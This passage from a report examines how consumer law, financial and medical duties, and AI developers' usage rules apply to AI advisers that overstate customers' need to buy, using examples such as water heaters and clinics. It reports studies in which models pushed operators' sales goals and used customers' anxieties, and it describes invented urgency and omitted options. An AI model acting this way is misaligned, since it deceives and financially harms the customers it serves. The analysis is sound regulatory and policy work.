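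A test result can also go out of date even if the operator changes nothing. Dong and colleagues found that two releases of the same model, Mistral-Small-24B, fell on opposite sides of the neutral threshold, one leaning against recommending action and the other towards it. An adviser that passes a test might fail it months later because the model's developer has updated it, so testers should keep their cases private and run them again.

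Undercover customers can also test whether an adviser misses real needs. With a chatbot, the customer can be fictional, so nobody goes untreated, whereas testing the Zurich dentists this way could have left a real patient without needed care. A tester can send a clinic's chatbot a photograph of a dark spot that dermatologists have identified as a melanoma, ask what it costs to remove, and see whether the chatbot quotes a price or advises seeing a doctor.

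## What do the law and AI developers' rules require of a business that deploys an adviser?

Suppose a plumbing company's AI adviser tells the owner of a sound 12-year-old water heater, "You need to replace it this week." Consumer law in the United States and the European Union forbids the company to mislead her like this, even if software wrote the sentence. The rules are less clear when the adviser only leaves out the option of waiting, or when plumbers would disagree about the heater. AI developers also limit what businesses may ask their models to do. But no regulator seems to have acted yet against a business because its AI adviser overstated a customer's need to buy.

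### One false sentence under US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances (FTC, 1983). It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's decision.

The sentence about the water heater meets every part of this test. It makes an express claim about the state of the tank and how long it will last. A homeowner who cannot judge a tank acts reasonably when she believes a plumbing company. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about safety and cost. It does not have to find a customer who was deceived or prove that the company meant to mislead.

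A notice under the chat window saying "for information only" may not protect the company, because the FTC warns that routine disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. The company may not be protected either if a plumber later inspects the tank and tells the owner the truth, because using deception to make the first contact can itself break the law. This matters for cosmetic clinics, where a chatbot may persuade a patient to book before a doctor sees them.

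Most overstated need is less blunt than this sentence. The table applies the FTC's test to the six forms set out earlier.

| Way of overstating need | How the test probably applies |
|---|---|
| Renaming a normal feature as a defect | A technical term can imply a false fact about the customer's condition |
| Lowering the threshold for action | The seller can call this an opinion, but customers may take it as a fact about when heaters fail |
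| Exaggerating a risk | This is a claim about safety, health or cost, which the FTC presumes to be material |
| Inventing urgency | This is an express claim, and often an easy one to check |
| Leaving out the do-nothing option | This is deceptive only if the silence makes the rest of the advice misleading |
| Replacing the customer's aim with another | This is hard to challenge if each statement is true |

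The FTC generally leaves opinions alone if customers understand where they come from and how far to trust them. It may act if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents the basis for it, or if customers reasonably hear it as a statement of fact. The FTC also accepts that a seller may lawfully leave out some information that would have helped the customer. "There are two choices, filler or surgery" is misleading because "two" excludes the option of having neither. It is probably lawful for a chatbot to answer a question about the price of filler without mentioning that the customer could skip it. In cases between these two, the FTC judges the overall impression, or "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

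The same test covers some cases where an adviser misses something the customer needs. "Heaters of that age often have years left" is true in general, but it misleads an owner who has just described a damp patch under her tank.

When a company aims its sales talk at a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC judges the effect on a reasonable member of that group. A chatbot can adapt its pitch to one person. Many of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested used customers' anxiety or money worries as a reason to accept an offer. A regulator could argue that such a pitch should be judged by its effect on a reasonable person with the same worries, although the FTC wrote its statement with groups rather than individuals in mind. The FTC (2016) also applies its deception test to advertisements whose format hides that they are advertisements, which might include a sales chatbot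 presented as an independent adviser.

US law also prohibits unfair practices. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers do not outweigh the injury. An owner who pays for an unnecessary heater loses a substantial sum, and she could not easily have avoided the loss because she had no way to judge the advice. In the invented test of the previous section, the sales goal added far more false claims of need than correct ones, which weakens any defense that the adviser also finds real faults. Advice may also be unfair even if every sentence in it is true, when it sells people things that do not serve their aims.

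### A computer check that always found a problem

The closest precedent involves much simpler software. From at least 2009, Support.com supplied the retailer Office Depot with PC Health Check, a program that Office Depot used to check customers' computers for free. The program began with some questions, and ticking any one of them triggered a report that the computer showed signs of malware, according to the National Law Review. Customers then spent millions of dollars on repairs. Support.com's staff did the repairs remotely, and the two companies shared the proceeds, the FTC says.

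In 2013 one of Office Depot's subsidiaries told its stores not to run the program on a computer they had just repaired, presumably because a ticked box would have made the machine look infected again. The companies settled in 2019. Office Depot paid $25 million and Support.com $10 million, which the FTC planned to use for refunds. The Miami Herald reported that the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Joe Simons, the FTC's chairman at the time, said they had tricked people into buying "costly services they may not need".

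The Support.com case shows that a business is responsible for a diagnosis its software makes, and that the software's supplier may have to pay too. An AI developer differs from Support.com if it sells a general model, takes no share of the repair revenue and never sees the operator's system prompt. A company like the one behind Javo, which trains a chatbot specifically to sell, is more like Support.com.

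Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, mention an airline chatbot that offered a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline, Air Canada, to compensate the passenger and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

No public enforcement action from 2025 or 2026 seems to concern an AI adviser that told customers an optional purchase was necessary. The FTC's best-known AI cases of 2025 were about companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The lack of cases is weak evidence of how sellers' chatbots behave, because few customers complain about a purchase they believe they needed, and regulators do not routinely see system prompts.

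### European law on claims of need

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 expressly prohibits traders from misleading consumers about "the need for a service, part, replacement or repair". A court would ask whether the false claim about the heater was likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchase decision she would not otherwise have made. It clearly was, since the owner would otherwise have kept her heater.

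The directive also bans some practices in all circumstances, including materially inaccurate claims about the danger to the consumer's family if she does not buy. "This boiler could poison your children" would fall under this ban if nothing suggested a leak. Another part covers traders who omit information the average consumer needs for an informed decision, which gives regulators some grounds to object when an adviser never mentions the option of waiting. Traders also may not exploit a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, such as a bereavement.

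Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking them, according to the law firm TLT. In March 2026 the CMA published a guide for businesses that deploy AI agents, Bristows reports. The guide is not law, but Cripps, another law firm, says the CMA expects businesses to test and monitor what their agents produce and will not accept an agent's autonomy or technical complexity as mitigation. A business that has never checked whether its chatbot presents optional purchases as necessary would therefore find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

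Reed Smith reports that the EU's help desk for the AI Act considers the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities potentially relevant to the design of AI agents. Both bans are in Article 5 and have applied since February 2025. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. The second covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

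Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A dentist's chatbot that frightened patients into having healthy teeth removed would probably meet that threshold. Selling one customer an unnecessary water heater probably would not, although the Act also counts harm to groups, so a regulator might add up the losses of many customers. It is unclear whether one false sentence amounts to a deceptive technique. The 2005 directive does not require a regulator to prove significant harm or the use of a deceptive technique, so it is more useful for ordinary purchases.

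### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the directive's substance, including its rules on misleading claims and omissions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the proposal is not yet law because the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. Businesses would have 12 months to comply after the regulation enters into force. *Digitalregeln* by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) cites a timetable under which it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

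The biggest change may be in enforcement. The Commission could itself investigate certain infringements that affect much of the EU, and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. At present it leaves this work to national authorities.

The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the list of practices banned in all circumstances has 62 entries, including presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making it seem that the customer has no option except the highlighted one. A chatbot that offers "filler or surgery" creates the second impression in words. It is uncertain whether a rule about interface design would cover the content of a chat reply.

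In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the draft act's recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. That could help a homeowner whose insurer has given her a month to replace her roof. They also point out that, despite its title, the act would cover unfair practices offline, so the same rules would apply to a clinic's chatbot and to the consultant the patient meets afterwards.

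Article 26 would add rules for software that can conclude contracts for consumers, including a retailer's own shopping assistant. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes one clause as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. Under this clause, if the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase, even if she has told it to buy without asking.

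Article 26 might cover a plumbing chatbot that can book and charge for a new heater, but probably not one that only gives advice and passes the customer to a salesperson. Financial services are exempt. The owner would also learn little about her tank from the disclosure. She can already guess that the plumbing company behind the assistant profits from selling heaters, and in the experiments described earlier, labels had weak effects on what people chose.

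### Advice about money

Financial law does more than ban misleading people. In the United States, investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to serve the client's best interest. Since 2020, brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers have also had to act in the customer's best interest and not put their own income first. A regulator can therefore examine whether the advice suited the customer without having to prove that any sentence was false. "To build real wealth you need our growth fund" would be bad advice for someone who needs the money for a house deposit next year, even if the fund is excellent.

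These duties apply when software gives the advice, and the SEC's case against Schwab shows that a firm can face enforcement action over an automated service. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for firms that use predictive analytics, including AI, to guide investors. Firms would have had to look for conflicts of interest in the technology and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. Many firms objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets, and that disclosing conflicts should be enough. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

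The withdrawal left the older duties in place but spared firms an explicit obligation to check their software for a bias before it reached customers. The older duties also leave large gaps. A US lender generally has no duty to act in a borrower's best interest, so a chatbot that offers a lower monthly payment at a higher total cost may be legal if it states the figures clearly. Rules for life insurance vary by state.

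### Medical advice and FDA clearance

Doctors and dentists have professional duties beyond those in consumer law. Under the American Dental Association's code of ethics, it is unethical to recommend and perform unnecessary treatment. Before treating a patient, a doctor must obtain informed consent, which involves explaining the procedure, its risks and the reasonable alternatives, normally including no treatment.

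Informed consent should therefore include the option of doing nothing, even if the clinic's chatbot left it out. But consent comes late, and a patient who has believed for a week that her eyelids need surgery may hear "you could also leave them alone" as a formality. The chatbot has no licence to lose, so the responsibility rests with the clinic and the professionals who use it to advise patients.

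FDA clearance of software that reads dental X-rays does not establish that a patient needs treatment. A developer usually obtains clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, with evidence of how accurately the software, or a dentist using it, finds disease. The agency does not assess whether a dentist should fill each tooth the software marks, how managers use the marks to coach their staff, or how much unnecessary treatment follows. A practice can fairly cite the clearance to support telling a patient that the software detected a shadow, but not to support telling them that they need a filling.

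### Proving a claim false when experts disagree

If every plumber who sees the tank calls it sound, a regulator can easily show that the adviser was wrong. A case like Joanna Stern's deep cleaning would be much harder to prove, because a practice could probably find a qualified dentist to defend the expensive plan.

US law puts much of the burden of supporting a claim on the seller. Alongside its deception policy, the FTC relies on a policy statement on advertising substantiation, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC can therefore ask the plumbing company what its chatbot's advice was based on. If the chatbot had only the heater's age, the company had no reasonable basis for saying "this week", whatever the plumbers later find. EU courts and authorities can also ask a trader for evidence of its factual claims.

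When plumbers disagree about whether a job is necessary, telling a customer "you need to" have it done hides that disagreement. A regulator could argue that this is misleading without proving either side wrong.

Regulators could also use the paired tests described in the previous section. A customer who hears "you need a new heater" assumes that the advice is based on the condition of her tank. If the adviser, given the same facts, tells many more customers with sound heaters that they need a new one when it has a sales goal than when it doesn't, the goal is part of the basis for the advice. The company has then arguably misrepresented that basis, and the FTC can act against an opinion on that ground. PC Health Check had a simple version of the same fault, because its verdict depended on whether a box was ticked and not on what the scan found.

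Such evidence describes the adviser's behaviour across many cases, so a customer who sued over her own heater would still have to show that the heater was sound. There would also be no difference between the two versions if the model recommended too much even without a sales goal, although its claims might still lack a reasonable basis. No court seems to have considered this kind of test.

### What developers let operators ask

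Developers can forbid more than the law does, because operators must accept their terms to use the model. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, whose current version dates from January 2026. It tells Claude to treat an operator's instructions much like those of a fairly trusted employer, and to follow unusual ones if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. But users must be able to trust that Claude will not be "weaponized against their basic interests". Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should not manipulate them against their interests, for example through false urgency. An instruction to tell every customer that their roof will not last the month would clearly break the rule against manipulation.

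OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts OpenAI's own rules first, the instructions of the operator (which it calls the "developer") second and the user's third. By default, the model should not mislead users by lying or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. In the 2025 text, an operator's explicit instructions can override this default, presumably so that a model can play a character in a game. The Model Spec therefore protects users less than Anthropic's constitution does, though OpenAI's usage policies separately forbid fraud and scams.

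Both companies' usage policies also require professional involvement in some kinds of advice. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review consumer-facing recommendations in areas such as healthcare, finance and insurance before they reach the customer. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A clinic's chatbot probably breaks either policy if it tells a patient that she needs an injection and nobody checks the advice, but neither requirement helps the owner of the water heater.

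Both the law and AI developers' rules distinguish between restricting an adviser and using it against the customer. A plumbing company may tell its chatbot to discuss only the company's own services, keep to a formal tone and say nothing about rivals' prices. The customer gets less help, but she can go elsewhere for the rest. If the company tells the chatbot to say that every heater over eight years old needs replacing, the customer would have been better off without the chatbot.

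The instruction "Do not mention waiting" is harder to classify. It is worded as a restriction, but it can leave the owner believing that she has to buy something. That depends on what the chatbot says when she asks whether to replace the heater. If it answers, "I can only help with replacements, so ask an independent plumber whether you need one", it has disclosed the restriction and she knows what advice she isn't getting. If it follows the same instruction by going straight to comparing models, it has misled her.

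A written rule also does not guarantee how a model behaves. In Jiang and colleagues' test, one OpenAI model often pushed the operator's goal and another almost never did. Customers generally cannot enforce these rules, because the contract is between the developer and the operator. The developer can cut off an operator that breaks them, but only if it detects the violation.

### Should an adviser owe the customer loyalty?

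Outside finance and medicine, an operator that avoids misleading its customers may still put its own interests first. Some researchers want to extend the fiduciary duty of lawyers and investment advisers to AI. Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks a shopping agent to find an item for under $500. The agent finds one at $425 but picks another at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

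Unlike that agent, which was working for the user, the plumbing company's chatbot works for the company. Under the legal definition that Riedl and Desai quote, an agent and a principal agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A customer does not expect a shop assistant to act for her in this way, because she knows that the assistant is there to sell, and she can treat the advice with caution.

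In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that a company should accept an adviser's duties if its conversational AI is designed to appear attentive and competent, because that design invites people to treat the system as an adviser. On this view, a clinic that calls its chatbot "your personal skin expert" can no longer claim, as a shop assistant might, that it was only selling. Erickson would have the system disclose conflicts of interest. For example, a system funded by payday lenders would disclose that funding when a user asked about business loans. If the conflict was serious enough, the system could decline to answer.

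Erickson answers the objection that such duties are unworkable by arguing that law firms and medical offices already meet them. The comparison is weaker for sellers, because a law firm charges for its advice, while a plumbing company advises for free because it hopes to sell heaters.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sets out more exactly when the duty would arise. The company must have discretion over interests central to the user's welfare, and the user must have come to rely on the company and be unable to protect herself. The company must also have undertaken to act for her, which it can do through the system's design. Lange holds that terms of service cannot cancel this undertaking. The duties fall on whoever has the relevant control, so an operator that writes a sales goal could owe the user loyalty in setting that goal, and the developer could owe it in training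 the model.

A company with a conflict of interest would have to eliminate it, neutralise it or stop using the adviser. It could be in breach even if it harmed no one. This would help greatly with credence goods, because nobody would have to prove, for example, that a replaced heater had been sound.

But Lange's account concerns assistants that people use over weeks or months, and people rely much less on a tool they use for a single session. The account might cover an app that photographs a customer's skin every month, but it probably would not cover a chatbot that answers one question about a water heater, even though that answer could cost the owner thousands of dollars.

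### What a duty of loyalty might cost

A business might stop giving free advice if the advice could no longer favour its products. In the earlier example of a treatment offered to 100 customers, the seller still earned 60 by calling it optional. Honest advice would therefore be profitable if 100 conversations cost less than 60 and the 30 customers who bought the treatment would not have bought it without the adviser. AI conversations are cheap enough to meet the first condition easily, but the second may fail because people who want whitening for a wedding might book it anyway. The business would then have less reason to offer advice, and customers with real problems might go without it.

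Separating diagnosis from sale would remove the conflict of interest, but the earlier experiments showed that it also has drawbacks. A weaker duty might preserve most of the free advice by letting the adviser promote the company's products as long as it is honest about whether the customer needs any of them.

Strict rules against overstating need could also lead advisers to miss more real needs. Suppose a regulator fines operators for false claims of need but not for missed needs. In the previous section's invented test, the adviser without a sales goal made false claims about 6% of sound heaters and missed 10% of failing ones. If it became cautious enough to make false claims about only 1% of sound heaters, but was no better or worse at telling sound heaters from failing ones, it would miss about 30% of the failing ones. Among 1,000 customers, 100 of whom need a new heater, 45 fewer would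 get a false alarm and 20 more would get no warning about a failing heater.

A fair rule would therefore count both errors. Current law only partly does this, because a false reassurance can be deceptive but a vague "ask a professional" rarely is.

### Registering the sales goal

Regulators could require operators to register the commercial goals they give the adviser, without regulating whose interests it serves. Texas's filing rule for home insurers, which helped reporters examine roof ratings, is a precedent. Erlei's experiments suggest that disclosing a seller's aim improves the market when the disclosure is truthful, and penalties could help deter false filings. A register would also give testers the operator's sales instruction, which they now lack.

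Shops do not have to register their sales scripts, and operators would object that their system prompts are trade secrets and that they rewrite them every week. A confidential register that only regulators could read would address part of this objection. The comparison with shops is also imperfect, because shop staff can ignore a script they find dishonest.

A register of system prompts would still miss some goals, such as Schwab's, which was part of a formula, and Javo's, which was part of its training. To cover these, operators would have to report what they trained or paid for as well as what they wrote. An entry such as "book as many replacements as possible" would give a regulator a reason to test that adviser first, though it would not prove that any customer had heard a false claim.
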